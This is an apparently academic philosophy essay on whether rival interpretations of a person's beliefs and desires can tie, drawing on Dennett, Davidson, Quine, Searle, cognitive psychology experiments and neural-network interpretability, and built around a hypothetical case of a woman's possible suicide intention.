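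John Anderson argued in 1978 that such experiments could not settle the matter. A theory of mental images has to specify both the images and the processes that operate on them. Let *R* be a process that turns one image into the next, and let *f* be a rule that translates each image into a description without losing anything. Then the process

*f* *R* *f*⁻¹

does the same work on descriptions. It converts a description into an image, rotates the image, and converts the result into a new description. A theorist can often find a more direct rule, such as one that changes the listed coordinates of each corner by one degree at a time. If each change takes a sixtieth of a second, both theories predict three seconds for half a turn. Anderson concluded that, without decisive physiological evidence, psychologists could not establish whether the representation was a picture or a description.

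Zenon Pylyshyn and Frederick Hayes-Roth both published replies to the argument in 1979. Critics can say that a copy may match someone's answers without reaching them in the same way. A copy that converts back and forth does extra work, which might show up in its speed or its errors. There must also be some reason why it goes through all the intermediate angles, when it could change a description to the final angle in one step. These are good reasons to prefer one theory, but they resemble the appeals to simplicity that failed to separate Brown and Jones.

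Brain imaging added the kind of evidence Anderson had asked for. In 1995 Stephen Kosslyn and colleagues scanned people as they pictured objects at different sizes with their eyes closed. The first visual area of the brain is laid out roughly like a map of what the eyes see, with the centre of view at the back. Small mental images activated the back of this area, and larger ones activated parts further forward. In 1999 Kosslyn's group disrupted the area with magnetic pulses, and people became worse at comparing striped patterns, whether they were remembering the patterns or looking at them.

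Pylyshyn was not persuaded, because activity spread over a map does not show that the brain uses the map's layout as a picture. The imaging results have also varied. A 2021 meta-analysis by Alfredo Spagna and colleagues found that imagery reliably engaged an area further along the visual pathway, but not the early visual areas.

Brain evidence mattered in this dispute because studies of sight had already shown, without relying on either theory of imagery, how the first visual area was laid out. Brown and Jones would likewise need a way to recognise a desire in the brain that did not come from either man's scheme.

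The other dispute was about memory. In 1966 Saul Sternberg asked people to memorise between one and six digits, then showed them a single digit and asked whether it was on the list. Each extra digit on the list added about 38 milliseconds to their response time. Sternberg inferred that they compared the digit they were shown with those on the list one at a time.

James Townsend showed that a search of all the digits at once could produce the same times. Suppose the brain has a fixed capacity, which it shares equally among the comparisons still in progress. With three digits, each comparison starts with a third of the capacity and runs at a third of the speed. When one comparison finishes, the others share what it was using. If the finishing times vary in a standard random way, called exponential, the next comparison always finishes after 38 milliseconds on average. A search through *k* digits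 therefore takes

*k* × 38 milliseconds

on average, or 114 for three digits, exactly as it would if the comparisons came one after another. The full spread of times can match as well as the average.

Townsend and others later found experiments that could separate the two theories by changing the speed of each comparison instead of the number of items. Suppose someone must notice two lights before pressing a button, and she needs 100 milliseconds to notice a bright light and 200 to notice a dim one.

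| How she checks the lights | Both bright | One dim | Both dim | Both bright + both dim − 2 × one dim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One after the other | 200 | 300 | 400 | 0 |
| Both at once | 100 | 200 | 200 | −100 |

If she checks the lights in turn, each dim light adds its own delay. If she checks them together, she already has to wait for the slower one, so dimming the other adds no further delay. Real times vary, but the last column should still average zero for the first method and be negative for the second. When Townsend and Mario Fifić applied the approach to memory search in 2004, some people seemed to search one item at a time and others all the items at once.

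The two theories of memory search therefore only seemed to make the same predictions. They agreed about one kind of experiment, though a cleverer one could separate them without anyone looking inside the brain. This is a reason to be cautious about calling a tie permanent. But the method requires that dimming one light slows the detection of that light and nothing else, and it is hard to see how anyone could change one of Ella's desires without changing others. If a friend paid off her debts, it would affect what she believed, planned and cared about, and Brown and Jones would disagree about what had changed.

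The finding that people differ also matters for Ella. Lewis hoped to interpret Karl by finding the best scheme for his whole kind. But evidence about how most people search their memories may not apply to a particular person, and the same could be true of evidence about how most people's desires affect what they do.

### Full access to the mechanism

Psychologists in both disputes had only limited knowledge of what was happening in people's heads. An interpreter who knew everything about Ella's brain might do better.

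Dennett's example of the two Turing machines suggests that knowing everything a device will do does not settle what it is computing. Suppose someone tests a device on the numbers from 1 to 15, and a lamp lights for 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 15. One observer thinks the device detects odd numbers but went wrong on 1 and 9. Another thinks it detects prime numbers but went wrong on 2 and 15. Each counts two errors, and both know that the device will always respond to these numbers in the same way.

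Dennett denied that there is a right answer in such cases, but he did not say whether the observers had looked inside the device. If they found a circuit that checks whether a number's last binary digit is 1, and a loose wire that explains the failures on 1 and 9, most engineers would call the device a faulty detector of odd numbers. Millikan would agree if its maker had designed it to detect odd numbers. But if they found only a stored list of the six numbers, which the maker had typed in at random, neither the mechanism nor its history would favour either observer.

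Sometimes even a complete physical description does not settle what a device computes. The philosopher Oron Shagrir describes a device with two inputs and one output, each of which can have a low, medium or high voltage. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If low and medium voltages count as 0 and high counts as 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the device computes "and". If only low counts as 0, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the same device computes "or".

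Shagrir thinks that what the voltages represent helps settle which computation matters. Others look at what the device is connected to. If it controls a door that opens only at high voltage, "and" explains what the device contributes. Nir Fresco, Jack Copeland and Marty Wolf argued in *The Indeterminacy of Computation* (2021) that, except in special cases, a system's physical workings do not determine which function it computes. They therefore thought neuroscientists should be careful about explaining what a group of neurons does by saying it computes a particular function. The same group might even perform several cognitive functions through different computations.

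Ella's brain is connected to her eyes, her hands and the rest of the world, which rules out many ways of grouping its signals, much as extra tasks ruled out interpretations of Dennett's thermostat. Shagrir's two readings also predict the same voltages, so they do not show that Brown's and Jones's conflicting forecasts could both survive. But they reveal a gap in the proposal to inspect the calculation behind someone's choice, because the inspector sees physical events and has to group and label them before she can say what the calculation is.

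Researchers who study artificial neural networks can see everything inside them, so they can test how far full access narrows the possible interpretations. Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions that were small enough to let them list every candidate explanation of what a network was doing. Many explanations met the field's usual standards. Several parts of one network could each reproduce its behaviour, and a single part could have several readings. Different algorithms also matched the network's internal activity. The researchers suggested that it may be enough for an explanation to predict a network's behaviour and let people control it, but that stricter standards may be necessary if we want a single explanation. Their results show that the usual standards are too weak to select one explanation, but leave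 open whether a better standard could.

*Two Black Boxes* (Dennett 1992) tells a story in which scientists have full access to a mechanism but cannot explain what it does until somebody supplies the right concepts. A wire joins two boxes. Pressing one button on the first box makes a red light flash on the second, and pressing the other makes a green light flash. Each press sends a string of 10,000 bits along the wire, and the strings almost never repeat. The scientists open the boxes, find a computer in each, and trace every step from button to light. But they cannot tell which light a new string will turn on without running it through the second box.

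Then the builders explain that the first button sends an English sentence that is, according to the first computer's database, true, and the other button sends one that is false. The second computer checks the sentence against its own database. After that, anyone can write a string that turns on the red light, such as "Whales don't fly". Philosophers in the story still argue about whether red stands for truth or for what the second computer "believes", but nobody proposes a radically different explanation.

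The story supports Dennett's claim that we can miss a real pattern while knowing every physical detail. It does not support the claim that two conflicting interpretations could tie, because the right interpretation has no serious rival once someone has thought of it. If brains are like the boxes, complete knowledge of Ella's brain might leave Brown and Jones disagreeing only slightly about how to describe her.

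Davidson's interpreter had only behaviour to work from. An interpreter of an AI system can start from the system's algorithm, internal states, history and the relevant facts about its surroundings. Chalmers imagines a program that uses these to keep a running list of the system's goals and judgements. To get from mechanism to beliefs and desires, the program would need a theory of how such facts determine what a state is about, and Chalmers says that we do not have anything close to a complete one.

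Most existing theories appeal to information or to use. If information is what matters, a state is about whatever it carries information about, as some neurons carry information about edges. If use is what matters, what a state is about depends on what it leads the system to do. According to Chalmers, information works well for perception and less well for abstract ideas like democracy, while use works better for abstract ideas but often leaves them indeterminate. Many philosophers therefore combine the two.

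In one of his examples, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello. They then trained a second program, called a probe, to detect from the network's internal activity whether a given square held a black or a white piece. When they changed the activity from the "black" pattern to the "white" one, the network made moves that suited a board with a white piece on that square. There is a strong case that the activity represented the piece, because it both carried information about the board and guided play.

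Doing the same for Ella's wish to die would be harder. To train the probe, the researchers needed many examples in which they already knew what was on the square. Chalmers notes that this is much more difficult outside such artificial settings, and that it is not obvious how to extend the method from beliefs to goals. A probe for the wish to die would need brain scans from people already sorted into those who had the wish and those who did not. If Brown or Jones did the sorting, the probe would learn to detect whatever that man calls wanting to die. The researchers would therefore need labels from someone else, most obviously the people being scanned.

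## Whether the person's own word breaks the tie

The obvious way to find out what Ella wants is to ask her. If she says she wants to live, most people would take this as strong evidence for Jones, and would trust her over either man. As Doyle (2021) describes it in *There's Something About Authority*, we seem to presume that what someone tells us about her current conscious state is true, and anyone who disagrees has to explain how she went wrong. Philosophers call this first-person authority. In *Still Pessimistic About First-Person Authority*, Barz doubts that anyone, including Doyle, has stated it in a way that is both correct and philosophically significant.

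Ella might be reporting something she knows and the two men do not. Her answer might also change what the men are arguing about, because people often try to live up to what they have said about themselves.

### Knowing that one means rabbits

In *Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person*, first published in 1987, Searle (2010) used this kind of self-knowledge against Quine. Quine thought that whether a word refers to rabbits or to undetached rabbit parts is as unsettled in English as in an unknown language. Searle replied that he knew which of the two he meant, so any theory implying that there is no difference is wrong. He blamed Quine's assumption that meaning consists only of dispositions to speak in response to stimuli. Simon Blackburn had objected in 1984 that an outsider may find my words indeterminate, but I know what I am saying when I say that rabbits are good to eat.

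Searle also thought that nobody could understand Quine's thesis if it were true. Gregory quotes him in *Indeterminacy and the Data of Introspection* as saying that we could not then hear any real difference between "rabbit" and "rabbit stage" (a brief slice of a rabbit's life). This doesn't follow, because a rival manual reinterprets both expressions at once. On the manual that pairs every body with the rest of the universe, "rabbit" and "rabbit's ear" still refer to different things, so a speaker can hear a difference between the expressions on either manual.

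In another of Searle's examples, an English speaker says that there is a rabbit nearby. Henri translates this into French as a remark about a rabbit stage, and Pierre as a remark about a rabbit part. Searle says both are simply wrong. *Objections to Quine and Davidson* (2020), a course handout on Searle's essay, calls the example facile. We recognise the mistakes because we already know the French for "stage" and "part", and Quine never said that a translator could change one word and leave the rest of the language unchanged.

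Saying "I know that by 'rabbit' I mean rabbits" doesn't break the tie, because a translator with a perverse manual can accept that sentence too and reinterpret "rabbits" the same way as "rabbit". Gregory argues that when Searle looks inward, he finds only his habit of taking his own language at face value. The habit is sensible, since a hunter told to spear two rabbits for a feast has no need to ask whether the speaker meant rabbit parts.

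Hossein Khani, in *Quine and First-Person Authority*, adds that Quine could not give up his behaviourism as easily as Searle supposed, because that behaviourism follows from his view that the physical facts settle all the others. Peter Hylton had defended Quine by saying that speaking a language just is having certain dispositions. Hossein Khani finds this unsatisfactory too, and prefers an account of first-person authority that takes no position on what meanings are.

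These replies show that Quine's view is consistent, but not that Searle lacks the knowledge he claims. Someone who rejects Quine's behaviourism has little reason to accept Gregory's account of what introspection finds. But even if Searle's argument succeeds, it does not settle Ella's case, because Brown and Jones agree about what she means by "live" and "die" and disagree about which of the two she wants.

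### Whether experience fixes what a thought is about

Some philosophers have tried to describe what Searle noticed. In 2002 Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued that conscious thinking has an experiential character of its own, beyond the words and pictures that accompany it. We can hear "Visiting relatives can be boring" as a remark about going to see relatives or about relatives who come to stay. The sounds are the same, but the experience differs. Horgan and Tienson thought that someone thinking that rabbits have tails can similarly tell that she is not thinking about collections of rabbit parts. Horgan and George Graham later used this idea to argue that experience gives thoughts determinate contents.

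The case for this view is strongest for feelings. Suppose an interpreter says that a man in agony is enjoying himself, and adjusts the other attitudes he ascribes to the man so that the interpretation fits everything the man does and says. Hardly anyone would think this interpretation was as good as the ordinary one. Likewise, the diner who always orders steak either enjoys the taste or does not, even though he would behave the same way in either case. If experience can differ while behaviour stays the same, two interpretations can make the same predictions and one of them can still be wrong.

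A person's own word is weaker evidence in the rabbit case. Someone who switches between the two readings of the sentence about relatives can say what has changed, and she would answer questions about the sentence differently. Someone who tries to switch from thinking about rabbits to thinking about undetached rabbit parts may find that her mental picture stays the same and nothing else changes. Horgan and Tienson report a difference, other philosophers report none, and it is hard to see how either side could correct the other.

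The view also has difficulty with beliefs that are not currently conscious. Ella believes that she should bring her queen out early, and she still believes it when she is asleep or cooking. Most of the beliefs and desires that Brown and Jones attribute to her are not conscious at any given moment. Searle proposed in 1990 that an unconscious state has content only because it could become conscious. That helps if we know which thought would come to mind, but Ella might think of death as a relief one evening and be horrified by it the next.

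Uriah Kriegel suggested in 2011 that unconscious states have whatever contents an ideal interpreter would give them. Adam Pautz starts from sensory experiences with definite contents and looks for the beliefs and desires that make most sense of the person who has those experiences. Both proposals give an interpreter more to work with than Davidson allowed, but two interpretations could still tie. Suppose Ella feels despair at night. Brown and Jones can both accept that she feels exactly what she says she feels, while Brown takes the despair as part of a wish to die and Jones takes it as part of a wish for her troubles to end.

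### Why people are usually right about what they believe

Davidson accepted both indeterminacy and first-person authority. In a 1984 essay, reprinted in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001), he tried to explain this authority without supposing that people look inside themselves. If they did, we could still ask why they see their own minds better than anyone else's.

Gilbert Ryle thought that knowing one's own mind differs only in degree from knowing someone else's. In his example, a man's conversation surprises his wife less than it did when they were engaged, and the man himself has had even more opportunity to observe it. Davidson disagreed, holding that a person keeps a special claim to be right about her own attitudes even when someone has just shown her to be mistaken, whereas an eyewitness who is often wrong loses her credibility.

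In his example, Davidson says "Wagner died happy". Suppose he and a listener both know that he holds this sentence true and that he knows what he means by it. Then he knows what he believes, but the listener may not, because she has to work out what his words mean and may get it wrong. Davidson thought a speaker could misuse a word now and then, but that it made no sense to suppose a speaker is generally mistaken about what his own words mean, because we could not interpret him at all.

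This explanation is compatible with indeterminacy. If rival interpretations differ only as temperature scales do, Ella can know what she believes without choosing between the sentences interpreters use to record it. That is a good reply to Searle, provided that the interpretations are related in this way. Smith (2006), in *Davidson, Interpretation and First-Person Constraints on Meaning*, notes a common complaint that Davidson's account is too third-personal and neglects what the speaker contributes.

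Davidson's argument leaves a gap for desires. If Ella sincerely says "I want to live", it shows that she knows which belief she has expressed, namely that she wants to live, but not that the belief is true. Davidson concentrated on belief, and he allowed that other people's evidence can overturn what someone says about herself, because an attitude is a disposition that shows in many ways over time. Brown can therefore accept that Ella is sincere and understands her words, but still say that she is wrong. Doyle's rule then requires him to explain her mistake. If he says that she is ashamed of the wish and has not admitted it to herself, that shame should show elsewhere in her life. If it does not, his excuse is little better than the story about the chocolates.

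Her answer is also more behaviour for the two men to interpret. Marta's friends, for example, already disagree about what her talk of leaving shows. If they ask her on Wednesday whether she will accept the job, they will learn something only if her answer would be likelier on one outcome than on the other. Suppose that 80 per cent of people who go on to accept such an offer say yes when a friend asks, and so do 30 per cent of those who go on to decline. If the chance that she would accept was 50 per cent, a yes raises it to

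0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.3) = 0.73.

Her answer is useful evidence about what she will do, but neither friend has to change his account of why she gave it. If the two accounts make the same predictions, no answer she gives could favour one over the other.

### Beliefs and opinions

In a 1978 essay, Dennett distinguished beliefs from opinions. A belief in his sense shows in how a creature behaves, and a dog can have one. An opinion is a sentence that someone has decided to endorse, much as a gambler places a bet, so only a creature with language can have opinions. A person's opinions can differ from their beliefs. A man may sincerely maintain that flying is safer than driving, argue for it with figures, and still grip the armrests whenever the plane turns. When Ella says that she wants to live, she shows that this is her opinion. Both men have to allow for this opinion, but her other behaviour may fit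 it badly.

Dennett argued in *Real Patterns* that putting a state of mind into words also makes it look more definite than it is. An experiment that Donald Rugg published in 1941 suggests how this can happen. He asked one sample of Americans whether the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy, and a similar sample whether it should allow them. Among those who gave an opinion, 54 per cent of the first group would forbid the speeches, while 75 per cent of the second would not allow them. Forbidding something is the same as not allowing it, so about a fifth of the answers seem to have depended on the verb. Anyone who asked only one of the questions would have heard a clear yes or no from people whose views were less clear. Ella's answer may similarly depend on whether her doctor asks if she wants to die or if she wants to go on living.

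This helps Dennett with rival interpretations that lead to different predictions, because it explains how a sincere answer could fail to settle what Ella will do or what she wants. It doesn't especially help him against Searle, whose complaint was about what his words meant. But many of our answers about ourselves are reliable. If Ella says she wants tea, she will nearly always drink it. Dennett would need a reason to think that her wish to live or die is more like people's views on public speeches than like her wish for tea.

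### How well people predict their own choices

If Ella knows things about her desires that Brown and Jones do not, we might expect her to predict her own choices better than they can. Richard Rorty suggested, in a passage Davidson discusses, that first-person authority began in roughly this way. People noticed that a person's own account explained their behaviour better than an observer's did, so they made it a convention to defer to the person concerned.

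Psychologists have since compared people's predictions with what they do. In 2000 Nicholas Epley and David Dunning reported asking students at Cornell University whether they would buy a daffodil at a coming charity sale. The students predicted that 56 per cent of their fellow students would buy one, but 83 per cent said they would buy one themselves. After the sale, 43 per cent said they had. So the students were more accurate about one another than about themselves. But people like to think they are capable of buying a flower for charity, and the error might be smaller for duller choices.

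Simine Vazire and Matthias Mehl studied more ordinary behaviour in 2008. About eighty students wore a device that recorded short stretches of sound over four days, and the researchers used the recordings to estimate how often each student did things such as talking to others or watching television. The students and people who knew them well also rated how often the students did these things. On average, the friends and relatives were as accurate as the students. Each side often knew something the other did not, so an observer could do better by listening to both.

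A 2010 study by Matthew Nock and colleagues is closer to Ella's case. They studied 157 people who had come to a psychiatric emergency department, using a timed sorting task to measure how readily each person associated death with themselves. The task predicted who would attempt suicide in the next six months better than either the patients or the clinicians did. One study of this size doesn't settle how good such a test is, and patients may have had reasons not to say what they expected. But the study suggests that asking someone like Ella would not always be the best way to predict what she will do.

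These results count against Rorty's suggestion, and against the idea that Ella's forecasts would easily beat those of two people who know her as well as Brown and Jones do. They do not refute first-person authority, since a student who said she would buy a daffodil may have fully intended to and then walked home another way.

Predicting one's own behaviour can also change it. In 1980 Steven Sherman reported a telephone study in which he asked people in Bloomington, Indiana, whether they would spend three hours collecting money for a cancer charity if asked. About 48 per cent said yes. When another caller made the real request a few days later, 31 per cent of those who had made a prediction agreed, compared with 4 per cent of those who had not. The predictions were too generous, but making them apparently brought people's behaviour much closer to what they had predicted. But in 2003 Jennifer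 Smith, Alan Gerber and Anton Orlich reported that asking people whether they expected to vote did not make them more likely to do so.

### Living up to an avowal

Victoria McGeer argues that a person who says what she intends is both reporting on herself and taking on a commitment. Other people hold her to it, and she tries to make her words true. If Marta announces that she is taking the job, her friends will plan a party, her landlord will look for another tenant, and she will find it embarrassing to change her mind. On McGeer's account, this ability to regulate ourselves explains much of our authority about our own minds. A man who repeatedly announces that he has decided to give up smoking, but doesn't stop, gradually loses that authority with his friends.

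Tadeusz Zawidzki extended the idea in *Mindshaping* (2013). He thinks people can predict one another largely because they have already made one another predictable, by imitating, teaching and correcting each other and by trying to fit their own descriptions of themselves. Crispin Wright gives a person's word an even larger role. According to Hossein Khani's account of Wright's view in *Intention and Judgment-Dependence* (2023), a person's judgements about her own intentions, when formed under ideal conditions, make it the case that she has those intentions. If so, Ella's judgement would settle what she intends as soon as she made it under those conditions, whereas for McGeer a good deal depends on what she does next.

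Suppose that Brown and Jones each tell Ella what they think of her. She has never asked herself the question, and at first both accounts seem possible to her. Then she says that Jones is right and that she wants to live. She renews her lease, books a holiday and tells her sister about it. From then on, she does what Jones expects in 80 of every 100 cases where the men disagree. The men still agree as often as before, and are as accurate when they do.

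| 1,000 choices | Both right | Only Brown right | Only Jones right | Brown's total | Jones's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before she hears them | 850 | 50 | 50 | 900 | 900 |
| After she adopts Jones's account | 850 | 20 | 80 | 870 | 930 |

The test that needed 780 disagreements to detect a one-point gap in accuracy would now need about 20. At twenty choices a day, with the men disagreeing on one in ten, Jones's lead would be clear in ten days, however long they had been tied before.

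Jones and Brown are still tied on the first 1,000 choices, so the table does not show that Jones was right all along. If Ella could just as easily have adopted Brown's account and lived up to it, in which case her later choices would have favoured Brown, we cannot use those choices to decide which man was right before she spoke. Her avowal then breaks the tie from that point on, and there need not have been any earlier fact for her to discover.

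It would be different if she could have lived up to only one of the accounts. Suppose Marta announces that she is staying, and then spends the spring miserable, looking at flats abroad. Her failure to settle down is evidence that she already wanted to leave before the announcement. What someone does after an avowal is therefore evidence about her earlier desires only to the extent that she would have failed to live up to the opposite avowal. We can't watch the same person try both. But if there is a fact about which one she would have failed to live up to, her earlier desires may have been determinate, though underdetermined by the evidence.

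Petter Johansson and colleagues tested something similar in a 2014 experiment in which they knew what people had first chosen. They showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes they used a card trick to hand over the rejected face as though it were the chosen one, and people noticed no more than a third of these exchanges. When people saw the same pairs again, they were more likely than they otherwise would have been to choose the faces they had first rejected, and they rated those faces as more attractive. An observer who saw only the later choices could easily have been wrong about the first ones.

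The authority Davidson gives speakers covers what they say about their present attitudes. Ella might sincerely say, a year later, that Jones had only put into words what she had always wanted. She would then be interpreting her past behaviour and memories to say what she wanted a year earlier, and Brown and Jones could reasonably disagree with her.

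## Whether both interpretations can be true

Suppose Ella has shot herself, and a coroner has to record whether she intended to kill herself. Brown testifies that she did. Jones accepts that she pulled the trigger, but says that she did not intend to die and that nothing she believed or wanted explains what she did. The two men have equally good records, and no further fact favours either of them. The coroner still has to decide what to make of the sentence "Ella intended to kill herself".

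### What the coroner could record

Brown and Jones cannot both be right about whether Ella intended to kill herself, because that would be a contradiction. Dennett thought that two conflicting patterns could be "equally real", but he did not say that Ella both intended and did not intend to kill herself. A frame of dots can contain both squares and diagonal stripes because the squares do not exclude the stripes. Brown and Jones would be compatible in the same way if Brown meant only that Ella's behaviour contains a pattern in which she intends to die, and Jones meant only that it contains one in which she does not. Both claims could then be true, but the coroner asked what Ella intended and could not learn that from either of them.

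Perhaps people have intentions only relative to a scheme of interpretation, as things move only relative to a frame of reference. A passenger sitting on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving relative to the platform, and both descriptions are true. Champagne (2013), in *Choosing between the long and short informational routes to psychological explanation*, gives a similar example. An ordinary observer sees the sun move in an arc across the sky, an astronomer describes the earth moving in an ellipse round the sun, and each has found a real pattern. But the observer and the astronomer agree about when the sun will set. Brown and Jones expected different things to happen to Ella, and whether she is dead does not depend on a scheme of interpretation.

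It is also very easy for a claim to be true relative to a scheme. The claim that Saturn caused Ella's death is true relative to an astrologer's scheme. A relativist can answer that only successful schemes count, but then has to explain what the successful ones get right.

Byrne points out a further problem. If we explain belief by what an interpreter would judge, we presuppose facts about what the interpreter believes. If it is only relative to somebody's scheme for interpreting Brown that Brown believes Ella wanted to die, we need that person's beliefs too, and so on. According to Byrne, Dennett disowned a view on which having a particular belief is like having style or talent, because he thought it involved relativism. But an account based on an interpreter's judgement need not be relativist, because we can specify one ideal interpreter, an idealised version of human beings as they actually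 are, and treat anyone who disagrees with her as mistaken.

Byrne imagines two physically identical people in identical surroundings. He says that if interpretations tie over whether they have a certain belief, an ideal interpreter would interpret both as indeterminately having it, rather than attribute it to one and not the other. He needs this answer to protect the principle that there is no mental difference without a physical one. He then sets indeterminate cases aside for simplicity.

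If Byrne's answer is applied to Ella, the ideal interpreter would give the coroner a definite verdict that it is indeterminate whether she intended to kill herself, and would correct both Brown and Jones for claiming more. This fits the view that only what good interpretations share is true, which McCarthy adopted as a rule and which resembles what Davidson and Lewis said about ties. An open verdict would come close, but it normally means that the evidence did not show what happened, and in Ella's case there would be nothing more for evidence to show.

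This view has some odd consequences. "Either Ella intended to kill herself or she did not" is true on both interpretations, so it is true, although neither half of it is true. Suppose she wrote to her sister that week. Brown thinks she was saying goodbye, and Jones thinks she was hoping for a visit. Then it is true that she had some reason for writing, but we can't truly say of any particular reason that it was hers. Philosophers who work on vagueness often accept similar results, such as that a mountain ends somewhere, though we can't truly say of any particular pebble that it is the last one on it. The view still allows most claims about Ella's mind to be true or false, because Brown and Jones agree on most of them, including that she knew the gun was loaded. But it implies that there is no fact about whether she intended to kill herself, which is what the coroner most wants to know.

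Finally, the coroner could treat both interpretations as useful approximations, neither of them strictly true. Dennett had compared beliefs to centres of gravity, and the philosopher Peter Smith objected that centres of gravity were only useful simplifications. The attraction between the earth and the moon does not act between two points, but assuming that it does is good enough for many calculations. We can also state the exact truth, that every part of the earth attracts every part of the moon, and calculate the error. But a more exact account of Ella would describe her nerves and muscles without mentioning intentions, so it is unclear how we could measure how close "she intended to kill herself" comes to it. Smith recognised that Dennett wanted beliefs to be more than approximations to such an account, since Dennett thought it would miss the pattern altogether.

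Fred Dretske also criticised the same comparison, but because he thought centres of gravity were perfectly real. Dennett replied that abstract points are easy to define, and gave the example of his "lost sock centre", the centre of the smallest sphere that contains every sock he had ever lost. He thought a centre of gravity differs from such a point because it is useful for describing real forces. But a body has only one centre of gravity. If two physicists put it in different places, they can hang the body from a thread and see which of them is wrong. The comparison may show that something abstract can be real, but it doesn't support the idea that two conflicting interpretations could be equally real.

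### Two forecasts and one death

Brown and Jones made different forecasts, and only one thing happened, so their interpretations look like two imperfect models of one woman. Suppose two weather models are equally reliable over a year, but one predicts rain in Leeds tomorrow and the other predicts a dry day. We would conclude that there is one atmosphere, which both models describe imperfectly, and that at least one model is wrong about something.

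Dennett answers that the two men disagree about which parts of the world are pattern and which are noise. Weather forecasters want to predict every wet day correctly, but Jones accepted in advance that his account would not cover some of what Ella did.

Simple arithmetic shows how two patterns can survive the same event. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, defines a pattern as something we can subtract from a set of data, leaving a remainder that we call noise. If *E* is the data, *P*₁ and *P*₂ are two patterns, and *R*₁ and *R*₂ are their remainders, then

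*E* = *P*₁ + *R*₁ = *P*₂ + *R*₂.

Suppose one observer thinks Ella drinks one more cup of coffee each day than the day before, and another thinks she alternates between three and five cups a day.

| Day | Cups | One more each day | Remainder | Three and five in turn | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Wednesday | 4 | 5 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
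| Thursday | 6 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Friday | 7 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

By Thursday each observer has been wrong by a total of two cups. They then disagree about Friday, and the first observer is right. Both equations still hold exactly, because the second observer's remainder has grown to include the new error. If Dennett claims only that each man's pattern is present in Ella's behaviour, with a stated amount of noise, then her death does not refute him. It can be true both that Brown's scheme fits 90 per cent of her choices and that Jones's does.

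But the coroner did not ask how well the schemes fit. Seven cups of coffee count as noise only relative to an account of how much Ella drinks. Champagne has an eliminative materialist (someone who, like Churchland, expects science to do without beliefs) argue that matter contains no distortion, so noise must have to do with our knowledge. If that is right, then when Jones calls Ella's death noise, he is telling the coroner only that his scheme does not cover it. You cannot use a map that leaves out footpaths to show that a field has none. Jones can therefore either admit the gap in his scheme, which gives the coroner no reason to reject Brown's explanation, or insist that Ella did not intend to die, which he must support with more than his classification of her death as noise.

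Dennett could reply that the coroner should then accept Jones's explanations wherever Jones succeeded. Ella would have intended to die when she pulled the trigger and wanted to live when she renewed her lease. That might be true if she changed her mind, but in general nobody could have predicted anything with an account that always adopts the winner's explanation, because its author would have to wait to see who won each disagreement. So Brown's success gives the coroner some reason to accept his explanation, but it doesn't provide a rule for interpreting Ella that is better than either man's.

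Dennett's reply to Richard Rorty suggests another way to assess the two accounts. Rorty doubted that we can explain the success of interpretation by saying that it corresponds to something real. Dennett answered that a sailor off the coast of Maine does better with an up-to-date nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas because the chart shows where the rocks are. If correspondence to something real does explain success, we can ask what success Brown and Jones have had where they disagree. In the invented record, each man wins 50 of their 100 disagreements. If each disagreement was a choice between two equally likely options, someone who relied on what the men agree about and tossed a coin for the rest would have done just as well, which leaves no success for the disputed parts of their accounts to explain.

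On these figures, an interpreter might do best to leave out the disputed attitudes. Suppose she can state the shared part in 100 bits, and that it shows which 100 choices it leaves open. Correcting the agreed predictions takes about 279 bits and recording the open choices takes another 100, so her total is 479 bits, against 569 for each man. Her interpretation is then the best by Dennett's measure, and it attributes to Ella neither an intention to die nor an intention to live. Unlike the bookmaker who pooled the two men's forecasts, she does not have to state both schemes, and her account is plainly an interpretation, though an incomplete one.

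Dennett needs a different kind of record to support the claim that each man has found a real pattern of his own. Suppose Ella chooses among four equally likely dishes, and that when the men disagree, Brown is right 40 per cent of the time, Jones is right 40 per cent of the time, and both are wrong 20 per cent of the time. A guess would be right only 25 per cent of the time, so each man's disputed attributions predict her choices better than chance. The same holds if the men disagree about unlikely acts, since someone who predicts rare acts and is right half the time is not just guessing. A lasting tie of this kind would be much better evidence of two patterns, but it would not show that Ella both had and lacked the same intention.

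### How real is a mildly real pattern?

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett placed his "mild realism" in the middle of five views about beliefs. Fodor's "industrial-strength" realism and Davidson's regular realism were stronger. Rorty's view was milder, since on Dennett's reading it held that the pattern exists only in the eye of the beholder, and Churchland's was the least realist. Dennett cared less about whether people called him a realist than about whether they understood his view.

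John Haugeland criticised both Dennett's view and its label, "mild realism", in *Pattern and Being* (1993). In *Back from the Drawing Board*, Dennett admitted that the label had been at least a tactical mistake. He also accepted Haugeland's complaint that he had not always distinguished the reality of a pattern from the reality of its elements.

This second mistake matters more for Ella than Dennett's brief admission suggests. People looking for patterns in a frame can first agree about which dots are black. But in Dennett's drawings of Brown's and Jones's pictures of Ella, each dot stood for a belief or other attitude, not a movement of her body. Brown and Jones disagree about some of these dots, so they have not simply found two patterns in the same elements. To give them shared data, we have to describe what Ella did in a way both accept, such as that her finger moved and the gun fired.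 Part of their disagreement is whether "she killed herself on purpose" belongs to the data.

Haugeland also argued that if patterns are both things we recognise and arrangements of elements, we would have to recognise the elements first. Dennett disagreed. Someone who sees a word at a distance may recognise it as "boat" from the context, and only then make out that the first letter is a *b*, not a *c*. Similarly, Brown may first see that Ella is in despair, and then recognise her letter to her sister as a goodbye. But a reader who is unsure about "boat" can walk closer and look at the first letter. If Dennett is right that no deeper facts settle what Ella wanted, Brown and Jones cannot check their interpretations of her letter in this way.

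Dennett declined to say more about what kind of thing a belief is. He wrote that he would feel obliged to once specialists in such questions had agreed about simpler examples, such as smiles, voices and centres of gravity. He offered a slogan instead: "Once you've explained everything that happens, you've explained everything." Everyone at the inquest can accept that a physiologist could in principle explain how Ella's finger moved. The slogan implies that a complete explanation of this kind would leave out no event in her mind, but it doesn't settle the coroner's question of whether the movement was part of an attempt to die.

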